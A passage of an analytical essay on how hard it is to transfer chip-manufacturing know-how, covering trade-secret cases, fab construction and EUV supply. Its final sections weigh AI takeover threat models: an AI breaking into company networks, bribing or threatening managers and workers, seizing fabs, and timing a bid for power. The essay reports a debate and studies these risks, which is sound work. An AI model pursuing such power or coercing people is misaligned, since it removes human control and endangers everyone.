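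TSMC sued SMIC in California in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and had asked some of them to bring trade secrets, including process flows. It also alleged that an SMIC executive had asked a TSMC manager for a list of detailed process information, and that she had supplied documents. SMIC denied wrongdoing. The companies settled for $175 million in January 2005, with no finding on whether the allegations were true.

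TSMC sued again in August 2006, claiming that SMIC had broken the settlement and was using TSMC's trade secrets in newer processes, including those at 0.13 micron and smaller. This time the case went to a jury in Alameda County, which found in November 2009 that SMIC had misused 61 of the 65 trade secrets in dispute. The companies settled before the jury could set damages. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC shares and warrants worth about a tenth of the company, and Chang resigned.

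The verdict proves that SMIC used TSMC's information, but not that it needed all of it. SMIC had other sources, since it had licensed a 0.18-micron process from Chartered, the Singapore foundry, and bought its tools from the same makers as TSMC. The time saved by each of the 61 secrets may have ranged from a few hours to a year.

SMIC's people probably did more than stolen documents to get its first fab running quickly. Much of those 13 months went on construction and installing tools, where a founder who had opened several fabs would help a great deal and a stolen process flow would not. Once wafers were running, someone who had worked on TSMC's 0.18-micron line would know what a normal result looked like. TSMC's documents would have been more useful to these people than to anyone else, since they could tell which pages mattered and fill in what was missing.

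### The plan to copy a Samsung fab in Xi'an

In June 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged Choi Jin-seok, a former executive of Samsung and SK Hynix, with using stolen Samsung data to plan a copy of its memory fab in Xi'an, China, about 1.5 km from the original. Prosecutors said that Choi had hired around 200 people from the two companies, and that between 2018 and 2019 his group had obtained the fab's floor plans, process layout and "basic engineering data", which sets out the conditions the clean room must meet.

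Choi denied these allegations. His lawyer told Reuters that the material had nothing to do with how to design or make chips, and that clean-room requirements follow public standards. The lawyer is partly right, since anyone can look up the standard for clean air, but they can't look up the vibration limits and gas purity that Samsung found it needed after years of running the fab. The pressures, temperatures and hose lengths on McDonald's list are a similar kind of information.

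The Xi'an fab was never built, because the investor, which Reuters identified as the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, pulled out. So nobody found out whether the plans would have worked.

Choi then set up a DRAM company in Chengdu with money from the local government. In September 2024 Korean police accused him and a former Samsung researcher of using Samsung's 20 nm DRAM process there. Police said the company started in 2020 and produced working trial wafers in April 2022, much faster than the four or five years such a project usually takes. That would be impressive if accurate, but the police had a reason to stress how valuable the secrets were. A trial wafer also needs only a few good dies to count as working, and the plant doesn't seem to have reached volume production before the investigation.

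### Samsung's DRAM steps at CXMT

The local government and a Chinese chip design company set up CXMT in Hefei in 2016. It began selling memory made on a 19 nm process in 2019 and is now China's leading maker of DRAM.

Korean prosecutors have brought two groups of cases over it. In the first, they accused a former Samsung department head named Kim of joining CXMT in 2016, passing it information on Samsung's 18 nm process and recruiting other Korean engineers. A Seoul trial court convicted him in February 2025 and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

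In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten more people, including former Samsung employees who had led development at CXMT. The prosecutors allege that one researcher copied several hundred process steps by hand before he left Samsung, reportedly about 600 steps on 12 pages. According to the prosecutors, CXMT's engineers then checked the list against Samsung chips they had taken apart, adjusted it to their own tools and ran manufacturing tests. They say this led to volume production of an advanced DRAM process in 2023.

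At about 50 steps to a page, each step got roughly one line. That is enough room for a material, a temperature, a pressure and a time, but not for the reasons for them or the corrections to individual chambers. Such a list would still be very valuable. As in the Lam Research game, narrowing the range of each setting makes a good recipe much easier to find, and a Samsung step list narrows hundreds of ranges at once.

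If the prosecutors are right, CXMT had that list in about 2016 but did not get the process working in volume until 2023. During those seven years it also had former Samsung engineers, generous funding and, until American export controls tightened in late 2022, fairly free access to foreign tools. Seven years may overstate the difficulty, because CXMT was building a company and its first fab at the same time and already had a simpler product on sale by 2019. Even so, CXMT does not seem to have been able to start production just by copying a recipe.

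CXMT also obtained many documents legally. In 2019 one of its executives said the company had obtained more than ten million files, or 2.8 terabytes, from Qimonda, a German memory maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009. Qimonda's last process was at 46 nm, so CXMT's engineers had to take the design several generations further. They could no longer visit a Qimonda fab to see how anything described in the files worked.

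### Were documents ever enough?

The table sets the cases side by side. For the contested ones, it gives what the owner or the authorities alleged.

| Case | Documents | Tools | People | Owner's help | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | Licensed | Existing fab, plus new tools | Experienced staff, working with Samsung's | Yes | 26 months from licence to products | Volume production |
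| Rapidus, 2 nm | IBM's research process | New | About 150 engineers trained in Albany | Yes | 31 months from agreement to working transistors | Volume planned for 2027 |
| Terafab, 14A | Intel reportedly supplying them | On order | Some hired from Intel | Reported, terms unpublished | Volume target late 2028 | Unfinished |
| Angstrem-T, 130 nm | Licensed | AMD's used line | Few from AMD, as far as is known | Little | About 8 years to trial production | Bankrupt in 2019 |
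| GlobalFoundries, Chengdu | Owner had them | Never installed | Local recruits | Planned | Closed after 3 years | No chips |
| SMIC, 0.18 micron | TSMC's, plus a Chartered licence | New | More than 100 from TSMC | None from TSMC | 13 months from construction to pilot production | Volume production |
| Xi'an plan | Samsung's fab data | None | About 200 from Korean companies | None | Never built | No chips |
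| Choi's Chengdu DRAM plant | Samsung's 20 nm process | Installed | Korean engineers | None | Under 2 years to trial wafers | No known volume production |
| CXMT, advanced DRAM | Samsung's steps, plus Qimonda's files | New | Former Samsung staff | None from Samsung | About 7 years | Volume production |

Every transfer in the table that reached volume production had experienced people on the receiving side. This supports the claim that documents aren't enough, but less strongly than it seems to, because no company tested documents and tools alone under fair conditions. A fair test would need a rich company with complete documents, the right machines, plenty of customers and nobody who had run the process or anything like it. Angstrem-T comes closest, but it had neither the money nor the customers.

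Such a trial is also unlikely, because a company that can afford a modern fab can afford to hire a few hundred experienced engineers and would be foolish not to. Successful transfers would therefore involve engineers who had moved, even if those engineers made only a modest difference.

The sample is also biased because owners sue, and prosecutors investigate, when a copy has worked well enough for someone to notice. A company that stole a recipe, failed to make it work and quietly closed would leave no court record. The lawsuits therefore probably make theft look more productive than it usually is.

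CXMT is the strongest evidence that documents leave a lot out, because its engineers allegedly had the steps long before they could make the chips in volume. SMIC's later history, by contrast, suggests how much experienced people can do without help from the company that owns the process. In October 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior research manager at TSMC who had then worked for Samsung, and it began volume production of 14 nm chips about two years later. TSMC had once sued in Taiwan to stop him from working for Samsung, arguing that he would inevitably reveal its secrets there. Liang wasn't solely responsible for SMIC's progress, since it already had a 28 nm process and thousands of engineers when he arrived. SMIC was also still about four years behind TSMC when it began making 14 nm chips in volume.

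## How long a leading-edge factory takes, stage by stage

A company with the documents for a process and the people to run it still needs a site, permits, a building and a couple of thousand machines before its engineers can run a wafer. In the tables below, "measured" means a real project took that long, "planned" means a company has announced that duration, and "assumed" means the figure is a guess.

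### Site and permits

A fab needs a large plot with little vibration, steady supplies of power and water, and room nearby for the companies that supply its gases and chemicals. In the United States, air pollution permits have often been the slowest part of the paperwork. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a White House finding that these permits can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The Environmental Protection Agency has since announced a goal of six months.

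Full federal environmental reviews took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. That figure covers every kind of project, and a fab needs such a review only if officials count it as a major federal action. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reports that reviews and local protests had kept construction from starting at some subsidised American chip factories, including a Micron memory fab in New York.

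A company can design the building, hire staff and order machines while it waits. Established chipmakers can often avoid much of the wait because they tend to buy more land than they need and build the next fab beside the last one.

### Construction

VerWey's study has the best historical data. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, and measures the time from the start of construction to the start of production. This period includes installing tools and running the first wafers, but not getting permits. The average was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan was fastest at 584 days, Taiwan averaged 654, and the Americas averaged 736.

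American projects averaged 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's averaged 642. VerWey thinks regulation is part of the reason, but he counts from the start of construction, so delays before that point can't explain the extra eight months. Lack of practice may explain some of the slowdown, since the number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s.

A fab's size seems to have little effect on how long the project takes. Fabs built to process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 to 731 days on average, depending on the region. But these averages mix old and new processes, and a leading-edge fab can take much longer. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months from the start of construction to volume production.

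Newer figures come from Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz said that a fab takes about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, from permitting and design to the start of wafer production. Exyte's own article, *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, gives 19 months for Taiwan but counts only to handover. If that means the day the builder hands the facility to the chipmaker, most of the tools may still have to be installed, which could add many months. Handover seems a likelier end point than the start of production, because Exyte builds fabs but doesn't run them.

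Blaschitz cites experience as one of the main reasons Taiwan builds fabs quickly. He says Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing would show, because the builders already know it. Construction therefore also depends on knowledge that isn't in the documents. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* adds that American permits are slow and American crews don't work around the clock.

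More workers can speed up construction. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. At an assumed 2,000 hours per worker per year, finishing in 24 months takes an average of 7,500 to 10,000 people, and finishing in 12 takes twice as many. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a total cost of more than $20 billion, so paying 50% more for it would raise the total by 15% at most. A rich company might gladly pay that to finish a year earlier. Finding the workers would be harder, at least in the United States, where McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says that few builders have experience with fabs and that other industries want the same people.

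### The queue for EUV machines

A company can order its machines during construction, but it has to order some of them very early. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which can cost $300 million each, according to RTÉ. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML took about 22 weeks to build and test one and wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks. Customers wait more than a year from order to delivery, so an order probably spends more time in the queue than in production.

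| Year | EUV machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | Measured |
| 2025 | 48 | Measured |
| 2026 | About 65, standard type only | Planned |
| 2027 | About 85, standard type only | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110, standard type only | Under study |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Tom's Hardware. The later ones follow from ASML (2026), which announced a 30% increase in capacity for 2027 and said it was studying another for 2028. The figures exclude the newer High-NA machines, which print finer lines. ASML sold four of these in 2025.

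In October 2026 ASML told investors that, even with this growth, its planned output for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It was already taking orders for 2028, and some customers were asking about 2029 and 2030. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) expected TSMC, the biggest buyer, to get 38 of the 88 machines available in 2027, though it wanted about 45.

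By July ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 output. A newcomer that ordered in October 2026 would therefore wait 15 to 26 months for a delivery slot in 2028, or 27 to 38 months for one in 2029.

The number of EUV machines a fab needs depends on its output. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, with 25 EUV exposures on each, needs 500,000 exposures a month. ASML rates its current standard machine at 230 wafers an hour. Assuming it runs at that speed 70% of the time, one machine can do about 116,000 exposures a month, so the fab would need five. Real machines often run slower than their rating because difficult layers need more light. Rapidus plans to install ten, according to TrendForce. Terafab has reportedly asked ASML for 100, more than ASML's entire planned output for 2027.

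ASML sells upgrades that increase the number of wafers an EUV machine can process per hour, so companies that already own these machines, unlike newcomers, can raise output without waiting for new ones.

ASML can't increase its output quickly because it relies on suppliers for most of the machine's parts and modules. ASML's *Strategic report* says the company has 5,100 suppliers. One of the most important is Zeiss, the German optics company. ASML is adding some capacity by testing less and using clean-room space that had been set aside for research.

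Copying an EUV machine would take far longer than waiting for one. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the company began work on EUV in 1997 and shipped its first system in 2010, and customers released the first products made with it nine years later. Part of that delay came from chipmakers, who needed one or two nodes to learn how to use the technology. Someone starting now would know that it can be done, but these dates give little reason to expect a working copy within a few years.

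### Installation and field engineers

An EUV machine ships in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Rapidus went from delivery to first exposure in three months, which its chief executive called unprecedented. The first High-NA machine took longer. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* said that 250 engineers from ASML and Intel would need about six months to install it in Oregon. All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months* reported that they assembled it in just under five months but still had to calibrate it. If all 250 worked on it throughout, assembly took about 100 person-years, though later machines should need less.

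The chipmaker then runs acceptance tests under conditions like those of a working fab. For a newer High-NA model, this means processing 175 wafers an hour and placing each layer to within 0.7 nm, according to Bits&Chips.

ASML trains its own engineers to do much of this work. When a customer moves a machine to another site, for example, ASML sends engineers who follow its procedures. Others work permanently near customers' fabs, including Intel's in Chandler, Arizona. A chipmaker therefore depends on ASML long after buying the machine.

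Manuals could not easily replace these engineers, because even ASML doesn't have complete documents for everything it has sold. Its PAS 5500 lithography machines date from the early 1990s, and nearly all are still in use. Experienced engineers are retiring, and ASML has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts to keep the machines running.

A company that can legally buy EUV machines gets some of this expertise with them. Companies barred from buying them, such as Chinese chipmakers under current export controls, have to do without both the machines and the expertise that comes with them.

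Connecting the rest of the tools also takes time. Rapidus had connected more than 200 tools by June 2025, 21 months after breaking ground, according to a company statement reposted by TechPowerUp. Exyte's example of a large fab has 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections. Crews can connect many tools at once, and engineers can test finished ones with short loops before others are unpacked.

### The timetable

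Once the tools work, the engineers run complete wafers, and each cycle takes 80 to 120 days. The length of the ramp that follows is the least certain. Futurum's analyst estimates that a new chip at advanced nodes takes about a year to reach commercial yields. Intel's 18A is a poor guide because Intel was still developing the process while transferring it. There is no public date for TSMC's first Arizona fab reaching full output.

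| Stage | Months | Basis | What sets the pace | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits (US) | 12–24 | Measured for some projects | Regulators, courts, neighbours | Design, hiring, tool orders |
| Start of construction to first major tools | 15–20 | Measured at Rapidus and TSMC Arizona | Labour and experience | Training staff at another fab |
| EUV order to delivery | 15–26 for a place in 2028 | Calculated from ASML's order book | ASML and its suppliers | Construction |
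| First tools to first test wafers | 7–16 | Measured at Rapidus and TSMC Arizona | Installers and field engineers | Short loops on finished tools |
| Test wafers to volume production | 6–8 | Measured at TSMC Arizona | Cycle time and number of faults | Installing more tools |
| Ramp to high yield and full output | About 12 | Analyst's estimate | Faults, cycle time, late tools | Selling the chips that work |

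The seven months are for Rapidus's small pilot line, so a full fab would need longer.

### Estimates for four companies

These estimates start when construction does and assume that the company already has its permits and that EUV machines arrive on time.

| Company | Months to volume production | Basis | Ramp (assumed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firm at home | 21–32 | Low end measured, high end partly planned | 6–12 | 27–44 |
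| Same firm abroad | 30–44 | Measured | 6–12 | 36–56 |
| Newcomer with a licence and experienced staff | 40–51 | Planned, no finished case | 12–24 | 52–75 |
| Newcomer with documents only | No estimate | No case | Unknown | Unknown |

A leading firm building at home takes an estimated 21 to 32 months. The low end is the Taiwanese average in the 2010s. The high end combines Exyte's figure of 20 months for the building with 12 months for tools and first wafers, the most that TSMC plans to need for that stage at its second Arizona fab.

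The range for the same firm building abroad runs from the American average in the 2010s to the time TSMC took for its first Arizona fab. The low end is a little optimistic, because that average includes American companies building at home and fabs for older processes. Even so, TSMC may soon beat it. Hartware reports that TSMC now builds fabs abroad in four or five quarters. Another 9 to 12 months for tools and first wafers would bring the total to 21 to 27 months, about as fast as in Taiwan, but no company has done this abroad yet.

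The estimate for a newcomer with a licence could easily be too low, because it is based only on one company's target. Rapidus aims for commercial production in 2027, 40 to 51 months after it broke ground. SMIC was much faster at 0.18 micron, but that process needed far fewer steps and no EUV machine.

For the newcomer with documents only, the most anyone can do is add up what it couldn't avoid. Building and equipping the fab took 22 months at Rapidus and 36 at TSMC's first Arizona fab, counting up to the first transistors or test wafers. After that, the newcomer has to rediscover whatever the documents leave out:

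| Full cycles needed, one after another (assumed) | Months at 80–120 days each |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8–12 |
| 10 | 26–39 |
| 20 | 53–79 |

Nobody knows which row is right, or whether even the last is enough. Even with help from former Samsung engineers, CXMT allegedly needed about seven years.

### Shortening one stage at a time

If a fab needs 24 months for construction, 9 for installation, 12 for qualification and 12 for ramp, it takes 57 months in all. These numbers are assumed, but the first three stages add up to 45 months, about as long as they took at TSMC's first Arizona fab.

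The EUV machine can arrive after the building is finished, in which case the building has to wait for it. If B is the building time, E the time until the first EUV machine arrives, and I, Q and R the months of installation, qualification and ramp, the total is

T = max(B, E) + I + Q + R

The table gives the total for three assumed delivery dates, all counted from the start of construction.

| Change | EUV by month 12 | EUV in month 18 | EUV in month 30 |
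|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 57 | 63 |
| Halve construction | 45 | 51 | 63 |
| Halve installation | 52.5 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Halve qualification | 51 | 51 | 57 |
| Halve ramp | 51 | 51 | 57 |
| Halve qualification and ramp | 45 | 45 | 51 |
| Halve qualification, ramp and construction | 33 | 39 | 51 |

If the machine arrives early, halving the time for qualification and ramp saves 12 months, and halving construction time as well saves another 12. If it arrives in month 30, halving construction time saves nothing. The formula slightly overstates the effect of a late delivery, because a company can install its other tools while it waits. Rapidus and TSMC install many tools in parallel.

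Better analysis helps most with qualification and ramp. If a company understood its process so well that it needed only one confirming run of about 4 months and no ramp, the total would drop from 57 months to 37. Those 20 months are the most that perfect knowledge of the process could save in this example, and saving them would require every tool to be in place on the first day of production.

Chipmakers can also get some of the saving in these two stages by buying inspection equipment. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal faults up to six weeks earlier than electrical tests at the end of the line. That figure is probably a best case, since ASML sells the machine, but six weeks is a large part of a full cycle of three or four months.

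Adding money and workers is the main way to speed up construction, at least until the site runs out of skilled people or space for them to work. Exyte also offers what it calls virtual commissioning, which tests a digital model of the fab before it is built so that engineers can find obstacles while they are still cheap to fix. This could plausibly save some rework, but Exyte gives no figure for the months saved.

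Installation needs people who have done it before. A chipmaker can hire more pipefitters and electricians within months, but it can't hire many EUV field engineers, because ASML employs most of them and needs them for other customers. Remote diagnosis might let each engineer look after more machines, but someone would still have to unload 40 containers and put the machine together.

A company can shorten its wait for EUV machines by ordering early or by buying another customer's place, if ASML and that customer agree. This doesn't produce more machines in the same year, so another customer has to wait longer. Over several years, money does increase the supply, as ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 show.

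Permitting is the stage a company can do least to speed up. It can hire better lawyers and submit a cleaner application, but it can't make a regulator or a court decide sooner. Changing the rules has helped. Intel once got a flexible air permit for its fab in Aloha, Oregon, which let it make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without asking for approval each time, as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed limit. VerWey reports that this saved the company hundreds of business days.

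## What the difficulty of transfer implies for AI

Even a leading chipmaker building at home takes more than two years to bring a new fab to full production, and nobody knows how long a newcomer with only the documents would need. These facts can support an argument that AI will gain power slowly:

1. Leading-edge chip production needs knowledge that nobody has written down.
2. An AI could get this knowledge only from the people who have it or from physical trials.
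3. Either way takes years.
4. An AI would need its own advanced manufacturing to gain decisive power, meaning enough power that people could no longer stop it.

If all four are true, an AI couldn't gain decisive power quickly. The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes close to this argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs.

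### Unwritten knowledge and secret knowledge

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, supports the first premise in a 2024 podcast interview alongside Jon Y, who makes videos about the industry. They describe etching know-how that passes from master to apprentice, and engineers who, after 30 years on one kind of problem, know intuitively what to do. "AI can't just learn semiconductors like that," Patel says.

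But he also says that companies keep much of the industry's knowledge to themselves, so it isn't on the internet. That knowledge may well be stored in files. An AI that a chipmaker had installed on its own network, or one that had broken in, could read the recipes in an afternoon, though it would still lack the intuition.

Patel believes that China has been hacking ASML for more than five years and already has its files, but that the machines are still very hard to build. If he is right, this supports the premise, as CXMT's long struggle with Samsung's process steps does. However, an EUV machine also needs parts from specialists such as Zeiss, so missing know-how may not be the only obstacle.

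Secrecy inside companies could give an AI an advantage. Jon Y says that the industry has become much more compartmentalised since SMIC's rise and that nobody knows the whole process, so a company can't get all of it by hiring one person. An AI with access to every department's records could look for faults that no single specialist would recognise, and Patel expects large gains from work that crosses these boundaries.

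### Learning while the engineers are still there

In Lee's thought experiment, the engineers vanish before anyone can question them. Cotra replies that companies will probably have trained AI systems on the engineers' knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that future systems may be able to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

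Her first reply is the more serious problem for the argument. If chipmakers spend years teaching AI systems to run fabs as part of ordinary business, an AI that later tried to gain power would already have the knowledge.

Lee questions whether the profits would be so large, since fabs have presumably automated most routine work already and replacing the remaining staff would save only their salaries. Cotra expects most of the gain to come from building more fabs, which Lee agrees would be profitable. Some assumed figures support Cotra's view. If a fab employs 3,000 people at $150,000 each, wages come to $450 million a year. If it sells 20,000 wafers a month at $15,000 each, opening six months earlier brings in $1.8 billion of extra sales, equal to four years of wages.

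Training an AI for this work would still be difficult. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries different actions and learns from a score which ones worked. A program can often be tested in seconds, but a chip takes about three months to make. An AI could learn faster from existing records of what engineers did after each fault and whether it helped. The second premise leaves out these records, which an AI could use without extra wafers or conversations with engineers.

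But the records contain only what sensors and staff put into them. If a technician can tell from a pump's sound that it is about to fail, she may log only that she replaced it. Patel also says that generative AI faces "a massive data problem" in the chip industry and that most fab tools run on Windows XP, which companies are afraid to touch. He says that as of 2024, AI had improved chip design but had barely reached manufacturing.

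Cotra suggests tracking how much of TSMC's work people still do. If her forecast is right, machines should take over noticeably more of it in the next few years.

### How much time better experiments could save

Patel wonders what would happen if engineers could run experiments 1,000 or 100,000 times faster. Software can sometimes achieve this in chip design, where a trial may need only a computer. On real wafers, a thousandfold speedup would cut a 100-day cycle to under two and a half hours. Rapidus promises 15 days for its most urgent lots. A more intelligent experimenter would have to save time mainly by needing fewer rounds of experiments.

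Suppose a new fab has 20 known differences from the original, and one of them is ruining the chips. At 100 days per round, repeatedly halving the list of possible causes takes 500 days. Engineers could instead give the differences five-digit binary numbers from 1 to 20 and run five lots at the same time. In the first lot, they undo every difference whose number has a 1 as its first digit. In the second lot, they do the same for the second digit, and so on. If only the first and fourth lots produce good chips, the cause is difference 10010, or number 18.

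This takes 100 days, plus another 100 to confirm the answer. Human engineers could use the same method. Noise or several interacting faults would make a real search much messier, but the example shows that good planning can make a search much shorter. The method still fails if the cause isn't one of the 20, although an AI might think of an unlisted cause sooner than an engineer would.

The third premise is probably true of new fabs anyway, because the building and the tools take years no matter how much the AI knows. In the illustrative timetable, even perfect knowledge of the process only reduced the total from 57 months to 37.

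In a 2026 interview, Dylan Patel considers, in effect, the reverse of Lee's thought experiment. The fabs in Taiwan are gone, but TSMC's process engineers have escaped by air. They have all the know-how, he says, but rebuilding the lost capacity somewhere like Arizona would take "a long time". He expects the world to be adding hundreds of gigawatts of AI computing a year by the end of the decade (measured by the electricity the chips use). Without Taiwan, he thinks the figure might be 10 or 20. Toolmakers would also struggle, because their machines contain chips made in Taiwan.

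Lee imagines losing the people and Patel imagines losing the machines, and both expect a very long delay, though these are informed guesses rather than calculations. An AI would start from a better position than in either scenario, because the world would still have both the engineers and the fabs unless the AI did something to lose them.

### Taking over a fab that already works

The first three premises are about starting production in a new fab. The fourth is only that an AI needs production, which it could get from an existing fab. The tuned tools, staff and routines would stay where they are, so the AI wouldn't have to transfer anything.

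An AI that controlled a company with enough money could buy chips from a foundry, as Nvidia does. It might also gain influence over a chipmaker whose managers relied on its advice, or it could bribe or threaten them. It could do any of this without knowing how to tune an etch, just as governments have power over fabs even though few ministers know how to run one.

An AI could also hire engineers to build a new fab. Patel says in the 2024 interview that a rival could offer TSMC's staff a far better life than their current pay allows. But a new fab needs hundreds of these engineers, and hiring them is hard to keep secret. TSMC noticed when SMIC hired its staff. A legitimate company advised by an AI could recruit openly, although it would still need years to build the fab.

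Seizing a working fab by force would be much less reliable. The fab would still need gas deliveries, spare parts and visits from the toolmakers' engineers, all of which could stop. Employees who wanted to resist could spoil wafers, and the ordinary variation in yield would make sabotage hard to detect. An AI would have fewer of these problems if the staff accepted its control or didn't know about it, so the fragility of a fab would protect people less in those cases.

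### How many people an AI would need

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself even if every human died. It would need chips, power plants, factories, and robots to maintain them. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In a debate with her, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

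This disagreement is mostly about robots. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because robots have clumsy hands, wear out quickly and cost a lot to repair. He says he doesn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view on how much automation would help it.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Annual doubling would take about as long. If factories made 10,000 useful robots in the first year and doubled output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th, assuming none wore out. Lee thinks those years haven't started, because today's robots aren't good enough.

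People would have to do whatever the robots couldn't. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million, automating 99% of the work leaves 300,000 people. Getting down to 3,000 requires automating 99.99%. Lee points out that the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a task, someone has to be at that mine.

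These people might not need much expertise. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a first stage of rapid industrial growth in which AI systems direct human workers, before robots take over. Introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez describes superintelligent systems using phones to coach unskilled workers through construction tasks. Lee thinks that workers with cameras and earpieces could in theory keep an AI-run society going a decade or more before robots could, though he hopes people would refuse.

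In a fab, AI coaching might replace some of the troubleshooting skill that Castanares said takes a couple of years to learn. A beginner could show the AI a strange reading and follow its instructions. But the AI would have to know the answer, and a camera can't convey how a seal feels when it is seated properly. Coaching would probably reduce the number of experts a fab needs much more than the number of people it needs to do the physical work.

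### Power without a new fab

Cotra rejects the fourth premise in her essay. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. They would need to be self-sufficient only if they wanted to kill everyone and survive.

An AI could start with the chips already in data centres. It could steal money, break into computer systems, persuade officials or gain control of weapons that someone else had built. Human rulers have always depended on other people for food and equipment, yet some have held power for decades.

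A defender of the premise could reply that such power isn't decisive, because workers could withdraw their labour. Chips need replacing, and in the 2026 interview Patel says that about 15% of Nvidia's newly installed Blackwell processors have to go back for repair or replacement. If people refused to make more, the AI would eventually run short. This dependence gives people power over the AI, but they may not manage to use it, because a refusal works only if a great many people take part, and the AI could bribe or threaten them one at a time.

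An AI might also develop a technology that replaces today's fabs. Cotra suggests small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. AI systems might design these by directing people and robots in laboratories. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a replacement, but thinks it could take decades.

The history of chip transfers gives some support to Lee here. If moving a familiar process to a new building takes many physical trials, inventing an unfamiliar one should take more. But those trials might be much faster. A microscopic machine that copied itself every five hours would go through 480 generations in the 100 days a wafer spends in a fab.

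### New chips, existing chips and catastrophe

Someone who finds the fab evidence persuasive might draw any of three conclusions from it:

- The supply of new chips can't grow very quickly.
- AI can't improve much using the chips that already exist.
- AI can't cause a catastrophe soon.

The evidence suggests that increasing the supply of new chips far beyond what existing fabs can make would take years, even with excellent AI advice. This conflicts with the fastest forecasts of industrial growth, at least if that growth relies on chips like today's. Davidson and Hadshar say that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days, and Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doubling.

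If a wafer takes 100 days to process and the number of chips doubles every week, that number grows about 20,000-fold while the wafer is in the fab (2 to the power of 100/7). It is very hard to see how fabs could keep up. Robots might multiply faster than chips for a while, but each robot needs its own computing power or a connection to a data centre. Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology in the last of their three stages, so the fastest growth they foresee may not depend on wafers.

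Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue more generally that many limits on AI's power are external and that AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In a fab, for example, a better algorithm doesn't make a film grow faster or get an EUV machine delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how slowly people and organisations adapt, which fits an industry where Intel required a committee to approve process changes.

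Cotra doubts that such obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was capable enough. Chipmakers have strong reasons to automate, and AI companies could build their own supply chains if existing firms were too slow. Terafab is an early test of that second possibility. Her estimate will look more reasonable if Terafab reaches volume production in 2028, as Musk hopes, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look better, at least for chips, if it is still struggling in 2032.

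The difficulty of transferring a fab is little guide to how much AI could improve on existing chips. In the 2026 interview, Patel says that running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper every year. If that continued through a three-year wait for a new fab, the same chips could do 1,000 times as much work of that kind. Progress might well slow, since researchers have been finding these savings with a growing supply of chips for their experiments, but the difficulty of copying a fab can't be used to estimate by how much.

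Existing fabs can also make better designs on their current processes. Patel said in 2024 that new chip architectures could bring hundredfold gains even if transistors never got any smaller. That is one analyst's optimistic estimate, but it suggests that computing power could grow considerably without a new process. Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to start after a rapid increase in AI's cognitive abilities and to go more slowly, which is consistent with slow fabs.

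Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends mostly on questions other than how hard it is to transfer a fab. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) starts its outline of the usual argument for existential risk with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, which doesn't depend on how long it takes to qualify an etching machine. An AI also wouldn't need to own a fab to help someone release a dangerous pathogen, and it could release one itself without a plan for surviving afterwards. Cotra is right that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone too early, but this gives it a reason not to try and doesn't make it unable to succeed.

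Narayanan and Kapoor also separate their economic and safety arguments, and say that a reader can accept either one without the other. They expect slow economic effects because adoption is slow. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't look especially hard. The slowness of fabs gives no reassurance to someone who disagrees with them about control.

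### Why an AI might wait

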